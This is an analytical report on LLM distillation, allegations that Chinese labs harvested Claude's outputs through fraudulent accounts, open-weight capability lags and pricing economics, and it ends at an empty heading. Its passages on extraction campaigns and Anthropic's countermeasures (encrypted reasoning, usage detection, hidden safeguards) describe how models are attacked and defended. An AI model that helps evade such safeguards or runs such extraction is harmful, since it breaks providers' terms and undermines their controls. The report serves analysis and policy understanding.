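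Reinforcement learning without a teacher did much worse at this size. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) collects results on the same mathematics competition, AIME 2024:

| Base model | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled from R1 | Distilled, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.7% |
| Qwen 7B | – | 55.5% | 69.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B | – | 28.9% | 43.1% |

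Different teams trained these models, and the exam has only 30 questions, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 47.0% and 72.6% is large. A student may not need much data. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) used R1's solutions to just 920 old competition problems, including the wrong solutions, which were about 15% of the total. It attributes the advantage over reinforcement learning to the student learning a more flexible way of reasoning.

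The data is also cheap. If each of DeepSeek's 800,000 samples were 5,000 tokens long, an outsider would have paid $8,760 for them at R1's list price of $2.19 per million output tokens, or $40,000 at GPT-6.1 Sol's price of $10. Developers also need a base model, but Alibaba and Meta released theirs for free.

### Cheap tiers and single-task models

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how well students learned to predict ordinary English text. For a student of a given size with a fixed amount of training text, better teachers helped up to a point, after which even better teachers produced worse students.

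Busbridge and colleagues also worked out when distillation works better than training a small model directly. Direct training is better if a developer wants one small model and has no teacher yet. If a teacher already exists, or if the developer will train several students, distillation is better up to an amount of computing that grows with the student's size. These results cover the first phase of training, on bulk text, and may not apply exactly to reasoning.

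A proprietary provider can use its flagship model as the teacher, so it does not have to pay for a separate one. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. This is one way a company can sell a model as cheap as GPT-6 Luna without cutting the price of its flagship. Some of the customers who leave the flagship then move to the provider's own cheaper models.

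Customers can distil too. Sacra's *Open-source models commoditize core technology* reports that teams such as those at Ramp, Notion and Databricks can train small open models on a frontier model's outputs to do narrow tasks. According to Sacra, this cuts their inference costs by about 90%, and the small models are faster and more consistent on repetitive work. Sacra is a secondary source and does not describe the tasks or how it measured the saving.

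A 90% saving is less impressive than it was, because customers can now get it by switching models. The agentic request that costs 3.3 cents on GPT-6.1 Sol costs about 0.2 cents on Luna or V4.1 Flash, without any training. Distillation is useful when the cheap model is not good enough at the company's task, and when that task is repetitive enough and its volume high enough to cover the cost of training and of chips that would otherwise sit idle.

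### Whether a student can pass its teacher

A student trained only to imitate its teacher minimises its loss by copying the teacher exactly, so nothing in the training rewards it for doing better. Yet earlier studies summarised in *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) found that a student as large as its teacher could match or even beat it.

Reinforcement learning is a more dependable way for a student model to surpass its teacher, since it rewards correct answers regardless of what the teacher would have written. In the AIME results above, it added 7 to 14 points to the distilled models' scores, but this does not prove that any of them overtook R1.

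Students can also learn from several teachers, each strong in a different subject. Song and Zheng warn that combining good specialists does not automatically give a student all their strengths. A student needs less capability for a narrow task. Gradient Flow's *Open Models Will Absorb Most of the AI Spend* argues from its author's experience that companies can often tune open models to beat proprietary ones on routine work.

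### The allegations against Chinese developers

OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In a memo to a US House of Representatives committee on 12 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work, according to a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times (2026). Google reported one campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

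Anthropic gave the most detail. On 23 February it alleged that three Chinese companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms:

| Company | Exchanges alleged | What Anthropic says the company sought |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
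| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marks for answers, rewritten replies to politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic said it identified each company with high confidence, in some cases with support from other firms that had seen the same activity. Outsiders can't check this because the evidence is in Anthropic's own records. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the accusation and uses it to argue for tighter controls on chip exports.

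The US government then took up the accusation. In a memo on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused mainly Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In July he alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, on a large scale for Kimi K3 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, said in a joint advisory that six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. According to MeriTalk, the advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

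Moonshot denied the charge and said that K3's gains came from its own architecture, which it had already described in a published technical report (心怡, 2026, *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短*). The same month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter defending distillation as a legitimate and common technique. OpenAI was among the companies that later signed it.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the September advisory groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened to retaliate if Washington acts against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Its description of distillation is accurate, and Anthropic says the same. The disagreement is about whether a company may distil a competitor's model without permission.

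The US response has lagged behind the accusations. A House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 22 April. The bill would require assessments of these campaigns, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported that in mid-October the government had still not put the accused companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms can sell to them. A month later Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the bill.

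The Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely, and the House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed it in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule does not restrict distillation itself, though Anthropic argues that distilling at scale also takes advanced chips.

### How much of open-weight progress comes from copying

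The American agencies made the strongest claim about Chinese laboratories, writing that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy" (quoted in CyberScoop). Anthropic said more mildly that the laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models. The AIME results make this plausible, because a teacher's written reasoning added 25 points to a 32-billion-parameter model's score. Gradient Flow, which is otherwise enthusiastic about open models, also thinks that Chinese laboratories rely too much on distillation.

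The number of exchanges is only a rough guide to how much a model gained from them. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are fewer than a fifth of the samples it took from R1 to train its own small models, which suggests they played a minor role unless they covered skills DeepSeek could not easily get elsewhere. The 920 solutions in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* show that a small, well-chosen set can have a large effect. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are harder to dismiss as minor.

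The charge that Moonshot distilled Fable 5 to build K3 depends partly on timing. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 in July. For part of that time, according to Gradient Flow, Anthropic had cut off Fable for everyone after Washington barred foreign nationals from using it. Moonshot could hardly have built a 2.8-trillion-parameter model around Fable's outputs in a few weeks, but it could have used them in the last stages of training. Anthropic says another developer, MiniMax, moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) cites researchers who said that evidence for the charge was lacking, some of whom pointed to K3's technical innovations.

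Some of the other evidence is weak. R1 sometimes named OpenAI as its maker, as one conversation in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) illustrates, but a model could pick that up from ChatGPT text on the public web. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood called R1 the first well-known distillation attack and pointed to a DeepSeek paper that described using external data, but such data can come from many places.

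Copying a model's answers through an API doesn't teach a developer how to run a model cheaply. Claude's answers contain nothing about DeepSeek's sparse attention, Moonshot's linear attention or the software that spreads experts over 144 chips. Chinese developers published that work, and much of their price advantage comes from it. So distillation probably explains more of what open-weight models can do than of what they cost. To measure its contribution, a developer would have to train the same model twice, with and without the teacher's outputs, and the companies that could do so have little reason to publish the result.

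Kratsios said that the copies are less capable than the originals but sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Such copies can still take sales from the original provider, since many customers don't need the full ability. The gap also means that a developer that relied on distillation alone would always trail its teacher model, while one that adds its own reinforcement learning need not.

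### What the defences cost honest customers

Contract terms are the cheapest defence against unauthorised distillation. Anthropic's terms prohibit it, and the company doesn't sell Claude in China. Terms are hard to enforce against a company in another country, so Anthropic also uses software to detect suspicious patterns of use and has tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups. The stricter checks mean more paperwork for students and small firms.

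Hiding the model's reasoning does the most to reduce the value of copied text, because reasoning made the R1 students so strong. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning in a block that the customer's software cannot read but returns with the next request, so that Claude can continue from its earlier work. Since 31 August 2026, new API accounts on several models get an error if they change the earlier conversation before sending the block back. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the rule applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

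Many honest developers change earlier turns, most often to shorten long conversations and reduce costs. They must now either rewrite their software to use Anthropic's tools for this or let the API discard the old reasoning, which can greatly increase the output tokens they pay for. On some models, reasoning that moves between unlinked accounts is also lost, so the next answer may be slower and more expensive. Anthropic says one benefit is that unchanged conversations are easier to cache.

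Defences that customers can't see also reduce their trust. In June 2026 Anthropic apologised for hidden safeguards in Fable 5 that gave some users weaker performance. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson told Fortune (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic said invisible safeguards could be narrower and quicker to ship because users can probe visible ones for weaknesses. Accounts differ on whether Anthropic meant the safeguards to stop distillation or to limit AI development work more broadly.

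None of this stops people from distilling models that are already open. Anyone can download R1 or one of its successors, see its full reasoning, and use it as a teacher with any method in the table above. Anthropic's restrictions can therefore protect only the abilities that Claude has and the best open-weight model lacks.

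## How far open-weight models trail the strongest proprietary ones

Distillation lets a developer copy part of a stronger model's ability, but only after the stronger model exists. The capability lag is the time between a proprietary model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model reaching it. Researchers measure it by taking an open-weight model's score and counting the days back to when a proprietary model first scored at least as high. Recent estimates range from about two to ten months, mostly because they use different tests and different rules for deciding when a model has caught up.

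### Why the lag is a length of time

The gap in points between open-weight and proprietary models depends on how the test is scaled as well as on the models. Suppose open-weight models always match the best proprietary model of four months earlier on two invented tests. On test A, the proprietary score after t months is t² ÷ 4, so progress speeds up. Test B has a maximum score of 100, and proprietary models halve their distance from it every four months, so their score is 100 − 80 × 2^(−t/4).

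| Month | Test A: proprietary | Test A: open | Gap | Test B: proprietary | Test B: open | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 8 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 12 | 36 | 16 | 20 | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| 16 | 64 | 36 | 28 | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| 20 | 100 | 64 | 36 | 97.5 | 95 | 2.5 |

Open-weight models trail the strongest proprietary ones by four months throughout, even though they appear to be falling far behind on test A and to have almost caught up on test B.

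Gaps in index points do not convert to time at a constant rate. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on one continuous scale. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The 31 points between Kimi and the leader therefore correspond to 93 days, while the 14 points between Ergo and Kimi correspond to 84 days.

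Measuring the lag in months can also mislead, because models improve more in some months than in others. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind in July 2026, a smaller lag than before, "but the months are denser now". If proprietary models improve faster than they used to, the same lag in months leaves customers of open-weight models with a larger gap in capability.

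### The current estimates

The lag also changes from day to day. It was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model came out. Raschka also gives release-day lags for earlier models: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo. The average lag over time is longer than the lag on release days because it includes the waits between releases.

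Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the leading proprietary ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading proprietary model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated the index many times on resampled data and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older proprietary model in at least 5% of the resamples.

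The 5% rule is lenient toward open-weight models. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's central score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, shows why the rule matters. It scored 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025, so its central score puts it at least five months behind. But its uncertainty range was 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the 156.2 scored by Claude Opus 4.7, released four days earlier.

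The gap has probably narrowed since. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at five points on the same index on 1 September, after K3's release.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests Chinese models, finds longer lags. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It compared 35 models on 16 benchmarks in five domains and placed them on a single scale, using a method inspired by item response theory, which is used in educational testing to estimate ability from the pattern of tasks a test-taker solves. An extra 200 points on this scale triples the odds of solving a task, so a model that solved a task half the time would then solve it three times out of four.

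Two months later CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June. Its overall ability was close to that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, so it trailed by six months. On cybersecurity it was close to Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of about four months.

A different index gives much shorter lags for the same two models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis and covers the 23 open-weight releases that each outscored every earlier open-weight model. DeepSeek V4 Pro has the shortest lag of the 23, at 2.2 months.

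| Model | Tests | Proprietary model at the same level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Intelligence Index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own assessment | – | 3 to 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five domains | – | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | about 6 |

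CAISI is part of a government that has accused both developers of copying American models, so its choice of tests deserves scrutiny. But the private benchmarks below suggest that its estimate of an eight-month lag for V4 Pro is not an outlier.

Cybersecurity has the most careful measurements of the gap, because governments worry about models that anyone can download and misuse. In October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best proprietary models from six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that recent open-weight models perform like proprietary ones released 4 to 7 months before them, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)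 found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models.

A model that trails by half a year can still be very capable. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, at about $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

### How the lag has changed

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the strongest proprietary ones by about a year. In a later study using the Capabilities Index, it found an average gap of three months, or about 7 points, from January 2023 to October 2025. That period includes 2024, so the estimates conflict, and part of the apparent improvement must come from a change of method.

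Nagle and Yue measured how long open-weight models took to match each new proprietary model, using scores from Artificial Analysis and from LM Arena, where people vote on models' answers. The average fell from 27 weeks in early 2024 to 17 and then to 13 weeks in early 2025. According to MIT Sloan, they also found that open-weight models averaged 89.6% of proprietary models' performance. The invented tests illustrate why this percentage means little. The catch-up times are more informative, but a measure of this kind can understate the most recent lag. A recent proprietary model that no open-weight model has matched has no catch-up time yet, so a study that leaves such models out will get too short an average for the latest period.

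The lag varies too much between individual releases to show a clear trend. SemiAnalysis rescaled scores from different periods so that the best result of each period was 100. Llama 2 70B, Meta's 2023 model, scored 39.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o, then seven months old, scored 95.5. SemiAnalysis counted that as a match, though a rule requiring an equal or higher score would not. On the Intelligence Index, V3 only matched Claude 3 Opus, which put it 9.8 months behind, the widest lag on record.

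R1 came out one month after V3. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that drew on 17 benchmarks, found that the gap was smallest around that time. The two analyses therefore put the widest and narrowest gaps a month apart, partly because they used different tests and partly because a single release can change the measured gap so much.

This makes forecasts from the trend unreliable. In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* extended the trend on one index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. Dborin, who works for the AI company Doubleword, had also doubted the forecast because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's measurements of how long a job AI agents can finish, and found that the length doubled every 3.9 months for open-weight models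 and every 5.5 months for proprietary ones. Proprietary models can currently finish jobs 1.74 times as long, so open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months if both trends continued, but either could change before then.

### What the tests can hide

Leading models get similar scores on a test they have nearly mastered, as they do on the invented test B by month 20. GPQA Diamond, the science exam behind many of the price estimates, reached this stage, and Artificial Analysis dropped it from its Intelligence Index in September 2026. Version 5 of the index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) published on 27 October, put 60% of the weight on tests whose questions or answers are private. The gap between the best proprietary and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12 because the new tests were harder and more difficult to prepare for.

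Tuning to public tests also affects the lag in months. In the LessWrong analysis, open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. Epoch AI suggests that open-weight developers optimise more aggressively for public benchmarks, and that its own four-month estimate may therefore be too low. Private tests may also cover harder or less familiar skills, in which case part of the difference would be real. The distinction matters little to customers, because their own work is private too.

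A lag in months should be more robust than a gap in points, because it depends mainly on the models' ranking, which barely changed when Zhu removed suspect benchmarks. However, the doubling on private tests suggests that the lag can still be distorted.

The gap also depends heavily on the task, as these results from version 5 of the Intelligence Index illustrate:

| Test | What the model does | Best proprietary score | Best open-weight score |
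|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Works through tasks in a computer terminal | Below 67% | 67% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes real software so that its maintainer would accept the result | 46% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 28% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) |
| CritPt v2, hard questions | Solves research-level physics problems | 72% (GPT-6 Astra) | 45% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carries out scientific research in a terminal | 63% (GPT-6 Astra) | 34% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
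| HLE-Diamond | Answers expert questions on reasoning and knowledge | 68% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 37% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

Kimi leads every proprietary model on one test but scores little more than half as high as the leader on two others. An index that gave Terminal-Bench 4.0 more weight would show a much smaller lag. A company choosing a model should therefore rely more on the test closest to its own work than on the average.

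Open-weight models tend to trail further on long agent tasks. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), AISI based its cybersecurity estimate on 70 tests of narrow skills and found somewhat longer lags on simulated networks, where an agent has to carry out many steps in a row. Mozilla's estimate from METR's data is more favourable to open-weight models, at about 4.4 months.

Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that public benchmarks miss many of the most impressive improvements in proprietary models. His explanation is that the newest skills are harder to copy through distillation. A model's written answers used to contain most of what a student model needed, but for coding agents the valuable part is now the training environments, which proprietary companies can keep private.

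Effort settings can also make an open-weight model look better than it is. Mowshowitz noted that K3's published scores all came from its maximum setting, which typically used many more tokens than Claude Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol used in similar tests. Two models with the same score are not equal substitutes if one needs more computation to reach it.

Kimi's good results suggest a shorter lag, but counting unreleased models could lengthen it. Laboratories may have reached a given score internally well before they sold a model that could do so, and Epoch AI's index leaves out models without enough public scores. The lag between what the best laboratory can do and what anyone can download may therefore be longer than any of these estimates. That matters to governments and to the laboratories' own research, but less for prices, since customers can't buy a model that its developer keeps private.

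Open-weight developers also delay release. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in Artificial Analysis' October results eight days before Moonshot published the weights. The best model that people could download at the time of those results scored 32. That was 26 points below the leader and below even Claude Haiku 5.5, a small proprietary model that scored 36.

### Who holds which part of the market

The lag applies to the strongest models. Customers who need less capability want the cheapest model that reaches a given score, and open-weight models are more competitive there. On Gundlach and colleagues' best-value line of November 2025, open-weight models held much of the cheap and middle range, and proprietary models held most of the top.

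That split had become less clear by July 2026. Artificial Analysis reported that the open-weight Kimi K3 came within three points of Claude Fable 5 on its index, at $0.94 per task instead of $2.75. It has since made the index harder. In the same eight days, three proprietary models undercut the $0.32 per task that GLM-5.2 had set a week earlier: GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.21, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at $0.26 and Grok 4.5 at $0.31. Proprietary companies can evidently compete at the cheap end of the range when they choose to.

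Customers who want to run a model on their own graphics card wait longer for frontier performance. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched it within a year.

### How long a new ability stays exclusive

For a proprietary provider, the lag on the day the weights come out is roughly how long it can sell a new ability before customers can get an open-weight substitute. It took 64 days for an open-weight model to match Claude Fable 5.1's general ability. In cybersecurity the lag is closer to half a year, and open-weight models have already caught up on the work in Terminal-Bench 4.0.

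A provider's lead is even shorter if another proprietary company catches up before open-weight developers do. In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index with 58 points at $10.04 per task, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27. A customer who finds Opus too expensive would look to OpenAI before Moonshot.

Mozilla compared the jobs that open-weight and proprietary agents can finish and found a difference only on jobs that would take a person roughly eight to twelve hours. Either kind of model can do shorter jobs, so a customer who has only those has little reason to pay for the proprietary lead, however many months it lasts.

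## How open-weight models limit what proprietary providers can charge

A customer who could use an open-weight model will pay extra for a proprietary one only if it does the job better, and only up to what the improvement is worth. The most a proprietary provider can charge that customer therefore depends on what hosting companies charge for the open-weight model, how much more often the proprietary model succeeds, and how much a failure costs the customer.

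### Why hosts' prices fall towards cost

Every company that hosts DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash runs the same weights, so hosts compete mainly on price, speed and reliability. Suppose a job costs each of two hosts 10 cents to serve and both charge 20 cents. If one drops to 19 cents, it can take most of the other's customers and earn 9 cents on many more jobs. The other host then has the same reason to cut, and the cuts continue until the price is close to 10 cents. OpenAI doesn't face this competition on GPT-6, because nobody else can sell it without permission.

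In practice, prices don't fall all the way to cost. Hosts have different chips and different numbers of customers, and their prices for V4.1 Flash differ more than twofold. These prices are still far below those of the strongest proprietary models. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, says hosted open-weight models generally cost less than 10% of what the frontier laboratories charge per token.

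### The largest premium a customer will pay

For a single job, the customer's expected cost is

price of the job + (1 − success rate) × cost of a failure

The cost of a failure is whatever the customer loses when the job goes wrong, such as the time of the person who finds the mistake and fixes it. Setting this total equal for the two models gives the most that a customer would pay for the better one:

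largest premium per job = (proprietary success rate − open-weight success rate) × cost of a failure

If the proprietary model succeeds on 95% of tasks, the open-weight model succeeds on 85%, and each failure costs the customer $5, the proprietary provider can charge a premium of at most 50 cents per task. If a new open-weight model succeeds on 93%, the limit falls to 10 cents, even if the new model is no cheaper and the proprietary model is as good as before.

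| Cost of a failure | Largest premium, 10-point gap | Largest premium, 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10 cents | 2 cents |
| $5 | 50 cents | 10 cents |
| $50 | $5 | $1 |
| $500 | $50 | $10 |

Customers differ widely in how much a failure costs them, so a provider with one model and one price has to choose which customers to lose. Selling several models helps because a cheap one can keep the customers in the top rows while an expensive one earns more from those in the bottom rows.

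At current prices the premium can be large. An average agentic conversation on OpenRouter, with 112 turns, costs about $3.74 on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 18 cents on DeepSeek V4 Flash at its launch prices. The extra $3.56 is worth paying for a 10-point gain in reliability if a failure costs more than about $36, which is less than most American firms pay for an hour of a programmer's time. For a 2-point gain, a failure would have to cost more than $178.

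### When the customer can try again

Some failures cost nothing except another attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the customer needs 1/p attempts on average, so

cost per completed task = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

An open-weight model that costs 18 cents per attempt and succeeds 85% of the time costs 21.2 cents per completed task. A proprietary model that succeeds 95% of the time has the same cost per completed task at 20.1 cents per attempt, so its 10-point advantage is worth only about 2 cents more per attempt.

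Most failures also take up someone's time. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, an analyst note from the research firm PitchBook, adds a failure cost F to each unsuccessful attempt:

cost per completed task = (cost per attempt + F × (1 − p)) ÷ p

Rolfes priced a task with 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens, and set F, the cost of a failed attempt, at $17, or about ten minutes of a worker's time with overheads. Claude Opus 4.8 cost 60 cents an attempt and succeeded 90% of the time, so a completed task cost $2.56 on average. Muse Spark 1.1, a cheap proprietary model from Meta, cost 13 cents an attempt but succeeded 75% of the time, so a completed task cost $5.83. Without the $17 failure cost, Muse Spark would have been cheaper, at 17 cents per completed task against 67 cents for Opus.

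This comparison is weak because Rolfes assumed the success rates, which nobody had measured. By the note's calculation, Muse Spark would match Opus if it succeeded 87.6% of the time instead of 75%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an assumed 88%, came within 6 cents of Opus. Measured success rates could therefore change the ranking.

By the same formula, the open-weight model V4 Flash would finish Rolfes' task for $5.68 at its April prices and a 75% success rate, only 15 cents less than Muse Spark. Each attempt would cost 1.2 cents, so making the tokens free would save less than 2 cents per finished task. Raising the success rate to 80% would save $1.42. When failures are expensive, then, open-weight developers put more pressure on proprietary prices by improving their models than hosts do by cutting token prices.

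With retries, the largest premium per attempt becomes

(proprietary success rate − open-weight success rate) ÷ open-weight success rate × (open-weight cost per attempt + F)

If a proprietary model succeeds 95% of the time and an open-weight model 85%, a failure costs $5, and the open-weight model costs 18 cents to run, the proprietary provider can charge a premium of at most 61 cents over the open-weight model. This is a little more than the 50 cents in the simple version. If the open-weight model's success rate rises to 93%, the limit falls to 11 cents.

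### Where the limit is loose

Proprietary providers can charge the largest premium for tasks where mistakes are expensive. Rolfes estimates that a failure costs almost nothing in drafting and internal search, but hundreds of dollars when a wrong answer reaches a customer or a regulator. At $300 per failure, a model that fails 2 percentage points less often saves an average of $6 per task, more than most agentic conversations cost.

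The retry formula assumes that each attempt is independent, so the limit is also looser when failures repeat. Rolfes notes that a model that misreads a task once will tend to misread it again. Suppose an open-weight model always solves 85 of a company's 100 tasks and never solves the other 15. Retrying will not help with those 15, so a proprietary provider whose model can solve them can charge a high price.

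The proprietary provider may sell far fewer tasks, though. If the customer can tell cheaply which tasks failed, it can send all 100 to the open-weight model first and only the 15 failures to the proprietary one. At the V4 Flash and Sol prices above, that costs about $74, compared with $374 for sending everything to Sol. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) recommends a similar division of labour between the company's own models, in which the stronger model, Sol, plans a coding job and the cheapest, Luna, carries out the well-specified parts. OpenAI is then paid for both.

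A shortage of chips lets all providers charge more. A host whose chips are all in use gains nothing by undercutting its rivals, since it can't serve the customers it would attract. DeepSeek charges double for V4.1 Flash at peak hours, and the most that a proprietary provider can charge at those hours goes up by the same amount.

Some customers can't use the open-weight model. Alderson points out that OpenAI and its peers offer service guarantees and binding confidentiality commitments that a cheap host may not. Others refuse models from Chinese developers, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed the frontier by about six months in early December 2026. For customers who rule out open weights, the next-best proprietary model limits what a provider can charge, and it can also leave little room for a higher price. On Artificial Analysis's October index, Claude Opus 5.5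 led GPT-6.1 Sol by three points and cost $8.77 more per task. If each index point were a percentage point of success, which is only roughly true, a failure would have to cost at least $292 to justify the difference.

Competition from open-weight models limits the price of a whole task, so a provider whose model needs fewer tokens can charge more for each one. OpenAI made this argument when it launched GPT-6 Astra, which it had trained to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder, although Anthropic had kept the price per token the same.

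### A threat can work without sales

Open-weight models can limit proprietary providers' prices even if customers don't switch to them. Alderson draws on the theory of contestable markets, in which even a monopolist behaves competitively if customers have a cheap and credible alternative. If the leading laboratories raised their prices fivefold overnight, Alderson argues, many customers would move to open-weight models, especially for less demanding work. The laboratories know this, so they don't attempt such increases. Patience (2026) makes the same point in *Patience on AI*, writing that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price."

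Alderson concedes that the theory is a loose fit, because it assumes that a newcomer can enter the market with almost no unrecoverable costs. Training a frontier model involves large costs of this kind, but a hosting company comes much closer to the assumption, since it can download the weights for free, rent chips by the hour and stop whenever the business becomes unprofitable. Once a developer has published a model, the market for serving it is therefore about as easy to enter as the theory requires.

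The argument is hard to refute with sales figures because it is consistent with both a small and a large market share for open-weight models. A better test is whether proprietary prices fall when open-weight models improve, and fall most for tasks those models can do.

### The Chinese price war of 2024

Chinese AI companies had a price war two years before American ones did. According to 心怡, it began in May 2024, when DeepSeek set its API price at about a hundredth of GPT-4 Turbo's. ByteDance advertised its Doubao model as 99.3% cheaper than the industry norm, Alibaba cut prices by 97% and Baidu made its main models free, all within about two weeks.

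DeepSeek published V2's weights, so the episode fits the argument that a cheap open-weight model drags proprietary prices down, especially as Alibaba's and Baidu's serving costs can't have fallen by such amounts in a fortnight. But there is also a simpler explanation. Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance sell cloud computing, and 心怡 explains that they could use cheap models to attract customers and recover the loss on rented computing. They might have responded in the same way to any rival that cut its prices so far, even one that kept its weights private.

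Start-ups paid more to serve a request than the big companies charged for one, so matching the price cuts meant losing money on every sale. In January 2025 the start-up 01.AI stopped training very large models, and its team joined Alibaba's cloud business. In one survey of 17 Chinese providers, more than 70% were raising prices by August 2025. Competition can therefore push prices below the serving cost for a while, which the simple limit argument doesn't predict, and prices can recover when weaker sellers leave. Proprietary providers can't count on the same relief from open-weight competition, because a published model remains available after its developer fails, and any host with spare chips can sell access to it.

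### What OpenAI and Anthropic charged in 2026

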